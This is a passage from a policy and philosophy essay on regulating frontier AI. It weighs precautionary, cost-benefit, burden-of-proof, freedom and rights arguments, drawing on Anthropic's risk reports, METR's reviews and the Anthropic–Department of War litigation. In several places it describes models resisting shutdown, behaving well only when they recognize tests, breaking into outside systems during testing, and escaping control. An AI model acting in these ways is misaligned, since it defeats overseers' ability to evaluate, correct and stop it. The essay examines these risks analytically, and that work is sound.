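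The strong form of the precautionary principle holds that if we cannot rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version limited to catastrophes, under which a government should end or heavily restrict any activity that could cause one through a "scientifically plausible mechanism". Developing frontier AI would probably qualify. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two such mechanisms. One is misuse. Researchers showed in 2022 that an AI system for designing medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The other is that a model with goals its makers did not intend might resist being shut down, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the model keeps running.

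The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle also forbids precautions. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and the smoke kills people. Nobody can rule out serious harm from a ban on frontier AI, which might delay a lifesaving treatment or leave the field to a less careful government, so the strong form forbids both building the models and banning them. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice the vivid danger and ignore the dangers their precautions create.

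One reply to Sunstein's objection is to count only realistic dangers. The philosopher Hopster, writing about climate policy, observes that scholars who disagree about much else in the precautionary principle agree on this restriction. It rules out far-fetched objections, such as that a licensing law might provoke a nuclear war. But delayed medicines and careless rivals are realistic possibilities, so the restriction does not answer Sunstein's objection.

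In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) applies the principle to AI by comparing humans with horseshoe crabs. The crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already threatens its own survival. Klotz infers that even an AI with the goals its makers intended might be dangerous, and that this uncertainty creates a duty of caution, but does not ask researchers to abandon AI. However, the history of crabs is poor evidence about the danger of any particular model, and a duty of caution could mean anything from a safety test to a ban.

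### Guarding against the worst outcome

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle in 2006 by specifying when it applies. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call the paper seminal. Gardiner borrowed from John Rawls, the American author of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), who had discussed a rule called maximin: compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a rule for everyday life this is absurd, because nobody who followed it would cross a road to collect a prize. Rawls thought it made sense only under three conditions, and Gardiner added a fourth:

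1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about any gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

**Unreliable probabilities.** Loss of control fits the first condition well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reports that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even over the next few months. Misuse fits less well, since testers can compare how far novices get toward making a weapon with and without a model's help. In both cases, a government usually knows something about the probability. It is useful to be confident that the chance of disaster exceeds 1%, even without knowing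 whether it is 2% or 20%.

The first condition may also be stricter than necessary. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is that people who lack precise probabilities may act as if the odds were against them. The other is that people may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds, as many do when they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. A government that gave bad outcomes extra weight in this way could favor caution even after testers had measured the risk.

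**Little interest in further gains.** Whether AI meets the second condition depends on which limit the government imposes. If officials hold back one new model for three months while existing models stay on sale, most people lose little. People might lose much more under a permanent ban on superintelligence, and someone with a fatal disease that a future model could help cure would care a great deal about that loss. Supporters of a ban can answer that no cure is worth extinction. That may be true, but it does not show that the condition is met, because the condition compares the possible gains with the life that caution guarantees, not with extinction.

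**Unacceptable outcomes.** Extinction is unacceptable, so releasing a model that might cause it meets the third condition. But maximin recommends caution only if the cautious option has a better worst case. If one country's ban led a rival to build the same model with fewer safeguards, extinction would be possible with or without the ban, and maximin would give no reason to prefer it. An international agreement would avoid this problem if rivals kept to it.

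**Realism.** Models have already broken into outside computer systems during tests, so some loss of control is a realistic possibility. But these incidents do not show that a model could kill everyone, and people who consider extinction far-fetched will say that this outcome, the one that matters most, does not meet the fourth condition.

Gardiner's conditions therefore support a short delay for testing more clearly than they support a lasting ban, though many people expect the opposite from a principle about worst cases.

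### Comparing the expected loss with the cost

Economists and many philosophers would use rough probabilities instead of setting them aside. On their approach, a limit is justified if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of catastrophe without the limit, r is the share of that risk the limit removes, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the limit. The left side is the loss that the limit prevents on average. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest chance of catastrophe at which the limit is worth its cost:

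p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a licensing law would cost $200 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, about a year of the world's economic output. The law's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of catastrophe without it is above 0.4% ($200 billion divided by half of $100 trillion). If the law would remove only a twentieth of the risk, that threshold rises to 4%.

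Two legislators could therefore agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and still vote differently. One thinks the law would halve the risk, and so expects it to prevent $500 billion in losses, well above its cost. The other thinks it would remove a twentieth of the risk, and so expects it to prevent only $50 billion. They disagree about how well licensing would work. Inspectors may miss a dangerous ability, and foreign developers may ignore American law. If the law caused a more reckless developer to take the lead, r would be negative, and no chance of catastrophe, however high, would justify the law.

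C is just as uncertain, mainly because a limit can delay benefits. Suppose AI would eventually help doctors prevent 100,000 deaths a year, and a limit delays this by one year. At $10 million a life, the delay costs $1 trillion, five times the assumed cost of the licensing law. Adding the two costs raises the threshold from 0.4% to 2.4%, even if the law halves the risk. A limit that holds back only one dangerous model, while others still assist medical research, would cost far less. The formula also doesn't account for who would bear the costs of delay.

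Very large losses cause a problem for the test. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people amount to a loss of $80,000 trillion, so a $200 billion law that halved the risk of extinction would be worth its cost if that risk were above one in 200,000. With L this large, the test requires almost as much caution as the strong precautionary principle, and Sunstein's objection applies to it too. An opponent who thinks the law slightly raises the chance of a war that kills everyone can multiply that chance by the same loss to argue against the law.

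The test also leaves out whether a developer wrongs people by exposing them to a risk. Someone who thinks the developer does wrong them might support a limit even if it costs more than it saves.

### What evidence of safety exists

The most detailed evidence about p for a particular model usually comes from its developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One of its main claims is that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and direct tests. It judges that each of these, on its own, shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely"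 or "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, as when four unreliable witnesses who have never met tell the same story. They add up to much less if the same mistake could explain them all. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize when they are being tested more often than the company believes. If a model behaved well only when it recognized a test, that would undermine the results of direct tests, and perhaps also Anthropic's favorable experience with earlier models.

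METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and in its training of the models to behave well. Such reassurance does not last as models improve, because a model too weak to do great damage provides little evidence about how a stronger one would behave.

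The reviewers were not very confident, calling Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubting that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

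METR's other reviews concern the danger that AI systems might speed up AI research beyond human control. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. By then the reviewers had seen a good deal of private evidence, most of which the public cannot check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

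Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic was late to notice an eleven-month gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological dangers. Anthropic also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A government can't decide what to do from either rating, because the licensing law in the first example would be well worth $200 billion if "low" means 1%, but not if it means 0.1%.

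### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this inconclusive, the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must supply enough evidence or lose the case. A licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act would put that burden on the developer, while a draft bill written by Anthropic would put it on the government. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the draft to lawmakers.

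Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). No other federal agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, but the court would not have to defer to the evaluators or the department.

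Suppose a new model is probably low-risk, but nobody can confidently rule out misalignment, as in METR's October review. A licensing authority could refuse approval until the developer produced better evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, a government that tried to block the model would almost certainly lose.

One argument for placing the burden on developers is that they know how they trained their models and can run tests that outsiders cannot. If a lack of evidence means a model may go on sale, its developer also has a reason not to look too hard for danger. The draft does require outside evaluation, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits.

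The opposite argument is that giving officials too much power is dangerous. Nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm, so an official who wants to punish a company can always call its evidence insufficient. Hashim thinks the draft reflects this fear, since the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. A court hearing makes such abuse harder. But as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out, the draft would tell the court to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. The risk of abuse is a good reason to require an independent judge, but not to have that judge consider the harm on only one side.

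The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not. If the claim is that a model *will* cause a catastrophe, the government must show a chance above 50%, more than a hundred times the 0.4% threshold in the first example. If the claim is only that the model creates at least a 1% chance of catastrophe, the same court could act much sooner. Requiring the danger to be "imminent" can also prevent timely action. A developer might publish a model's weights months before anyone uses them to build a weapon, and by the time an attack was imminent, a court order could not recall the copies.

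Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", in a statement quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It later promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that the draft would clearly be better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law.

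A legislature can divide the burden between the government and the developer. Under an emergency order in the July version of FRONTIER, for example, the model is off the market while the two sides argue, but the government still has to produce its evidence.

### Resilience instead of prohibition

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments can act before danger is proven without taking drastic precautions. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. In their view, researchers may invent a new method quickly, but companies need time to turn it into products, and people and institutions need longer to adopt them. They think this leaves time to find and correct problems. They therefore recommend resilience, which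 means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a government can help hospitals repair their software to guard against AI-assisted hacking, and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders to guard against biological weapons.

Resilience has an advantage when nobody knows how likely the danger is. Screening DNA orders helps against a terrorist who uses a foreign model, an illegal copy or no AI at all, whereas a domestic ban works only if the government can control the dangerous model. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For instance, restricting AI to a few approved companies could concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems.

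They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, and the threshold formula shows why this can be worthwhile. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, and a ban would cost $200 billion and halve the risk of a $100 trillion loss. Banning now yields an average net gain of $2.325 trillion. If a study first revealed the true figure, the government would ban only in the 10% case and gain $2.4 trillion on average, so the study is worth up to $75 billion. But this assumes that waiting for the study adds no risk. If waiting adds more than a 0.075% chance of the catastrophe, the government should ban first and study afterward.

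Whether waiting is that safe depends on how the danger arises. Slow adoption protects people from harms that spread as businesses and the public take up a technology, but not from a model that escapes during testing, before it has any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and they reject the prospect of a sudden leap in AI abilities. METR's finding about the early warning threshold gives some reason to doubt the second view, though it falls well short of showing that such a leap is coming.

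Better defenses would help against a threat of extinction, but resilience also requires survivors who can recover and learn from the harm. LSE's *Risky Business* discusses a version of the precautionary principle that reserves precaution for risks to whole global systems and treats local, recoverable harms in the ordinary way. Under this version, a government could rely on resilience against most cyberattacks and still forbid a model that might cause extinction.

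Defenders of rapid development can answer that delay also causes permanent losses. If a limit delays a cure that AI would have helped find, repealing the limit will not bring back the patients who died waiting. But the survivors of a mistaken limit can see the harm it does and change it, whereas nobody would be left to correct a mistake that killed everyone. This is a strong reason for extra caution about extinction, but not about every event that the bills call catastrophic. A society can recover from an accident that kills 50 people, and the lives lost to delay may well outweigh a risk of that size.

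## Freedom from interference and freedom from unchecked power

A limit on AI can prevent more harm than it causes and still reduce people's freedom. How much it reduces their freedom depends partly on what freedom is, and philosophers disagree about that. A law that makes people less free on one account may make them freer on another.

### Three accounts of freedom

In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin described negative liberty as non-interference, meaning that you are free to the extent that other people don't obstruct your actions. He contrasted it with positive liberty, or being one's own master. He distrusted that ideal because rulers could claim to free people by forcing them to do what their "true" selves wanted.

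On a third account, freedom is the real ability to act. A student who cannot afford a frontier model is then not free to use it, even if no law stops her. Berlin did not think that merely being unable to do something makes a person unfree, but others do, or at least think that a free society must give people real options.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that freedom requires more than non-interference. A slave whose kindly master never gives him an order suffers no interference, but the master could start tomorrow, so the slave flatters him and takes care not to annoy him. Pettit holds that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will". Freedom as non-domination means that nobody has such power over you, even if they would never use it. Philosophers call this republican freedom, after the Roman republic. Hamilton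 (2025) explains in *Digital Domination* that this view also makes some interference acceptable. For example, an alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks up the drink.

Suppose a law requires a license to release a frontier model, and the licensing board approves every application within a week. On the non-interference account, the law makes developers slightly less free, because they can no longer release a model without asking. It may make other people freer if it keeps criminals from using a dangerous model to lock a hospital's computers, because such an attack is also interference.

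If freedom is the real ability to do things, a law's effect on freedom depends on how it changes people's options. A small company that cannot afford the paperwork loses an option, and so does a patient if the law delays a useful medical tool. But a law that prevents a fatal accident preserves all the options that the victims would have lost.

On Pettit's account, the board's record of approvals matters less than the limits on its power. If the board must apply published tests, give reasons and defend its decisions before an independent court, the law restricts developers without dominating them. But a board that may refuse a license for any reason dominates every developer, even if it has never refused one. Developers would then hesitate to criticize the government.

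### Companies that answer to nobody

The republican argument for regulating AI applies Pettit's test to developers. A frontier developer decides which requests its model refuses, which customers to cut off and when to release a model that could endanger people who have never used it. If no law governs these decisions, the people they affect have little say in them, so the developer can use its power over those people at will. A state that cares about freedom should therefore hold the developer accountable.

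Hamilton makes this kind of argument about AI, though his cases come from advertising and social media rather than frontier models. In one, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that ads on other devices won't spoil the surprise. He has changed his behavior to avoid what an algorithm might do, even though none has interfered with his plans. Hamilton admits that the stakes are low. They were higher when X, Elon Musk's social network, complied with Turkish leaders' demands to censor posts before an important election. In the case closest to frontier AI, OpenAI blocked a man who had used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, a decision that may have been reasonable but was made by a private company.

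Hamilton acknowledges that recent research has eased some fears about social media algorithms, but he thinks their power to influence people is enough to make people unfree. He also accepts that his argument could apply to television and newspapers. If so many institutions dominate people, a legislature cannot decide which ones to regulate just by identifying those that do. It would also have to compare how much each can do to people, how easily people can escape it, and what already holds it in check.

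Suppose a developer tests its models carefully and has always kept to a sensible safety policy. By Pettit's test it still dominates people, because its directors could drop the policy tomorrow. Defenders of non-interference, such as the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that unused power reduces freedom only so far as it makes interference likely. They would say that people lose nothing if the developer is certain never to abuse its position. This reply is good when applied to a person whose character we know well, but weaker when applied to a company, which may get new owners or run short of money. Even someone who rejects Pettit's theory therefore has a reason not to rely on the developer's good intentions alone.

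Users who dislike how one company's chatbot behaves can also switch to a rival's or run an open-weight model at home. Hamilton answers a similar point about social media in two ways. First, avoiding the platforms can be extremely difficult, since Google, for example, collects data through email and document storage that many people need for work. Second, people who leave still live under politicians whom the platforms may have helped to elect.

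His first answer is less convincing for chatbots than for social media, because switching chatbots is usually easier than leaving a network where all one's friends are. His second is stronger for frontier AI, because giving up AI does not protect anyone from a disaster it causes. Competition can protect customers from high prices and annoying refusals, but it gives the public no control over catastrophic risk and may push developers to release models sooner.

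The republican argument also does not clearly cover accidents. Pettit counts something as interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen another person's choices. A developer whose model escapes by accident has made no such attempt. A republican can answer that the developer chose to expose people to the danger without giving them any say, but that is close to the complaint about imposing risk without consent. The idea of domination most clearly adds something to that complaint when a developer could use its power on purpose, for instance to favor a political candidate in its model's answers.

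### The Department of War and Anthropic

Regulation checks a company's power by giving power to officials, who may also dominate people. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War in 2025, illustrates this risk.

Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law did not yet adequately address the surveillance AI makes possible.

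On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump and Hegseth then took four measures against it, which two courts have reviewed.

| Measure | Legal basis | Position in November 2026 |
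|---|---|---|
| All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products | A social media post by the president, which cited no statute | Judge Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Military contractors may do no business of any kind with Anthropic | A social media post by Hegseth | Judge Lin ruled that he had no authority to order this |
| Exclusion from sensitive military systems | A procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Judge Lin struck it down |
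| Exclusion from the department's supply chain | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude once the department had installed it. The day after the department completed the designation, a senior official there emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage. Lin also made clear that the department was free to choose another supplier.

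In September, a D.C. Circuit panel reached the opposite result about the 2018 law, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. It took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. The worry applies even if Anthropic has no remote access, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford 2026).

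Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing by the full court that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

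The government's supporters also appeal to accountability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. A republican should take this argument seriously, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors.

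But the test that applied to users also applies to the department. The department could switch suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that it had many others to choose from, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to a different one. A seller who declines a buyer's terms has little power over a buyer with good alternatives. Thayer's argument would be much stronger if one company controlled a model that the country needed to defend itself.

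Limiting the government to lawful uses also does not fully protect citizens, as Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, explained in Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Officials generally need a warrant to tap a phone, but they can buy personal data from commercial sellers and analyze it, and the relevant national security laws do not count this analysis as surveillance. Until recently, tracking an ordinary person this way took too much of analysts' time to be worthwhile. AI could do the work of millions of analysts for almost nothing, so the government could gain power over people without any change in the law.

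In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit set out conditions that keep state power from being arbitrary. Officials should act under general laws that people can know in advance, different bodies should share power, and those affected should be able to contest a decision before someone impartial. The Department of War did poorly on the first two. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and Anthropic could hardly have known that this might include an American supplier in a contract dispute. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) makes a related complaint about the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling although Congress's own words described different threats. As for sharing power, Hegseth set the deadline, announced the penalty and signed the designation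 himself. The memorandum giving the reasons came three days after his announcement.

Pettit's third condition was better met, though late. Anthropic got no hearing before the penalty took effect, but it could sue, and one court stopped most of what the government had done. A small company might not have been able to pay the lawyers or survive long enough to win.

### Reviewing models without a licensing law

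The US executive branch also tests some frontier models before release, under an arrangement that began as voluntary. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later turned into CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. None of the three federal bills has become law, so a developer could decline to take part without breaking a licensing law. The White House task force's request for outside audits also comes from the executive rather than Congress.

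On the non-interference account, voluntary review is the mildest possible measure. Pettit's account is less reassuring, because it makes a developer's freedom depend on what officials could do if it refused. In his post about Anthropic, Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help while agencies phased out its products. Officials who ask another developer for early access to its model need not repeat the threat, because the developer can remember it.

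A licensing law could therefore leave developers freer, in Pettit's sense, than a voluntary review. To meet his conditions, the law would have to name the dangers that justify a refusal, set a deadline for decisions and require written reasons. It would also have to allow appeals to an independent court and bar officials who buy AI for the government from any part in approving it. The emergency power in the July version of FRONTIER meets some of these conditions, because its orders expire and the developer can demand a hearing.

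These protections are mainly for developers. People who would be exposed to a dangerous model also need a way to challenge an approval. Otherwise, the company and the board could decide between themselves how much risk everyone else must bear.

### The argument for watching everyone

Some philosophers think safety could eventually require giving up far more liberty than any of the current bills would take away. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, cities might not have lasted long. The bombs turned out to require rare materials and large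 facilities, but nobody knew that in advance.

Bostrom argues that if people keep inventing things, they may well invent a "black ball", a technology extremely likely to cause devastation under current conditions, and they could not uninvent it. States can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, countries can't reliably cooperate, and at least a few people would use almost any weapon. To be safe, civilization would need much better global governance and policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt in advance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor, and estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world output. He does not claim to know that a black ball exists, and he recognizes that a tyrant could use the device.

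The American philosopher Michael Huemer is a libertarian, which makes his version more surprising. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, calls it one of the few arguments against liberty that he finds hard to answer:

1. Human extinction would be an immense loss. If humanity lasts another million years at its present size, about 100 trillion more people will live, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of 100 million lives.
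2. As technology advances, it lets people do more at lower cost, for harm as well as for good.
3. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply.
4. Among eight billion people, at least one will want to.
5. Controls on specific technologies and defenses against specific attacks will not be enough to prevent it.
6. Therefore, humanity may survive only if everyone is under close watch at all times, including government officials.

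Huemer asked his readers for a better solution, and some disputed premise 3. One reader suggested that as weapons improve, humanity may also spread to other planets, so that no single person could reach everyone. Huemer replied that we seem much closer to being able to destroy a planet than to living on several.

He supports premise 5 by arguing that nobody can foresee every threat and that attack is usually cheaper than defense. In the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union that it would answer any missile defense by building more missiles, which cost less than the defense. But if nobody can foresee how someone might destroy the world, the people watching the cameras may not recognize the preparations either. Universal surveillance would work best against known dangers, but so would narrower controls.

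A more serious objection is that surveillance states are a catastrophic risk too. One reader pointed out that governments have historically been the best means of destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but answered that this leaves open how to stop a dangerous individual. That is true, but his own reasoning requires counting both dangers. Suppose universal surveillance lowers the chance of extinction by three percentage points but raises the chance of a permanent world dictatorship by five. If such a dictatorship would destroy 80% of the value of the future, the added risk is as bad as a four-point rise in the chance of extinction, which outweighs the three-point reduction. Nobody knows the real numbers, but an argument that leaves out the risk of dictatorship cannot show that surveillance makes the future safer.

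Monitoring the officials too is meant to reduce that risk. But somebody must still decide whose recordings to examine and whom to arrest, and those people could protect one another. Bostrom noted that even building such a system and leaving it switched off would be dangerous, because someone could later turn it on. On Pettit's account, the system would make people less free even while it was off, as the kindly master's unused power does.

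### Watching a few developers instead

Bostrom and Huemer describe a world in which almost anyone can obtain the means of destruction. Frontier AI is not yet like that, because so few companies build it, and the number of people with access makes a great difference to the argument. If N people have access to a dangerous technology, and each independently has a chance q of trying to use it for mass murder in a given year, the chance that at least one of them tries is

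1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is one in a billion and N is eight billion, an attempt is almost certain (99.97%). If only 5,000 employees have access, the chance falls to 0.0005%. Even if each employee is a thousand times more likely than the average person to make an attempt, the chance is about 0.5%. A state that wants to keep N small can inspect a few companies and their data centers without requiring everyone else to wear a camera. The companies must still protect the model weights from theft, and the calculation leaves out accidents and loss of control, which can happen without malice.

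Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, doubts that enforcement would stay this narrow. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he points out that people can train models on the same chips they use for computer games, and that thousands of volunteers could connect their machines over the internet. A government that wanted to stop every such project would have to monitor personal computers. Howard quotes the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who thinks doing this exhaustively would be ethically unacceptable.

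But a licensing law need not stop every such project. Linking gamers' computers into something that rivals a purpose-built data center would be hard to organize and harder to hide, so a law that covers only very expensive training could still address most of the danger. Howard's objection becomes more serious with time. Suppose the cost of training a model with a particular dangerous ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years, which thousands of organizations could afford. Regulating a few large developers can delay the spread of a dangerous ability and give governments time to build defenses, but to stop the spread permanently, governments would have to monitor more and more people.

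### Whether limits concentrate power or prevent it

Howard objects to licensing mainly because it would concentrate power. A general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be put to some harmful use. Regulators who insist on safety will therefore let the public reach powerful models only through restricted services, while a few companies keep full access. If AI becomes as powerful as those regulators fear, the companies could dominate everyone else, and ambitious people would try to join them, steal from them or take over the licensing board. Howard thinks the board itself might become the most powerful group in the world. He would instead regulate risky uses of AI, require disclosure and support open models, trusting that most people would use them to create and protect.

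Part of this argument is hard to dispute, since a license adds to the cost of entering a market that few can enter already, and large companies have more money to spend on influencing the board. But the high cost of training and the companies' own decisions to keep their weights private would concentrate power even without licensing. Howard himself lists other causes, including Google's hoard of data and the use of AI to build better AI. And even if most people would use a powerful open model well, Huemer's argument requires only that one person would misuse it. Howard's alternative is safe only if the many defenders could stop that person in time.

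Dickens (2026) argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that superintelligence itself is the greater threat to liberal democracy. Today, the next few most powerful people can together resist the most powerful one, but they might not be able to resist whoever controlled a superintelligence. If so, people would keep their civil liberties only because the controllers allowed it, like Pettit's slave with the kindly master. This would be true even if the AI did exactly what its controllers wanted, and even if they were elected officials when they built it.

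Dickens considers spreading the power by giving everyone a capable AI assistant. Developers would then improve the technology in steps so small that the newest version could never defeat all the older ones together. Whoever builds a superintelligence may refuse to share it, and Dickens gives this plan perhaps a 1 to 10% chance of avoiding that problem. The plan would also need an international treaty, monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down data centers if a country broke the rules. A ban would need much the same tools, so Dickens prefers a pause. If he is right, sharing superintelligence widely would still require the intrusive enforcement that Howard wants to avoid.

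Both warnings may be too gloomy. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) defends democratic government and market economies as the best approach even after AI has transformed society. It argues that such pessimism underestimates the institutions that have brought liberal societies through earlier predicted crises. That record is encouraging if AI advances gradually and several rivals stay closely matched. It is weaker evidence about a world in which one group could defeat all the others, because courts, elections and competitors can't restrain a group strong enough to ignore them.

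If Dickens's fear is justified, a prohibition on superintelligence must also apply to the state that enforces it. Ball, who wants AI to stay in private hands, told Mounk to imagine a government that owned every bank and could see and control everything people spent. A government that closed private laboratories and then built its own superintelligence would have far more power than the one Ball described, and no company would be left to compete with it.

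## Rights of developers, users and the public

Most laws restrict freedom without wronging anyone. A one-way street may annoy drivers, but it does not wrong them. People who object to limits on AI therefore often make a stronger claim, that the limits violate the rights of developers or users. Supporters of limits reply that the public has rights too, including a right not to die because of someone else's model.

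### What a right is

A right is a claim that places a duty on someone. If you have a right to keep your letters private, your neighbor has a duty not to open them. The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld distinguished such claims from liberties. You have a liberty to do something if you have no duty to refrain from it. American developers are mostly at liberty to publish their models, because no law forbids it, but that liberty alone doesn't oblige Congress to leave the law as it is. To show that a ban would wrong them, developers need a claim that places a duty on Congress not to ban publication.

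Legal rights exist because a constitution, statute or court recognizes them, while people have moral rights whatever the law says. Slaveholders, for example, violated the moral rights of people who had no legal rights. Legal and moral rights can also differ in AI cases. *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June for false statements in its AI search summaries. An American court might treat the same summaries as protected speech. Both courts could be right about their own country's law, but that would leave open whether Google morally owed anything to the people its summaries misdescribed.

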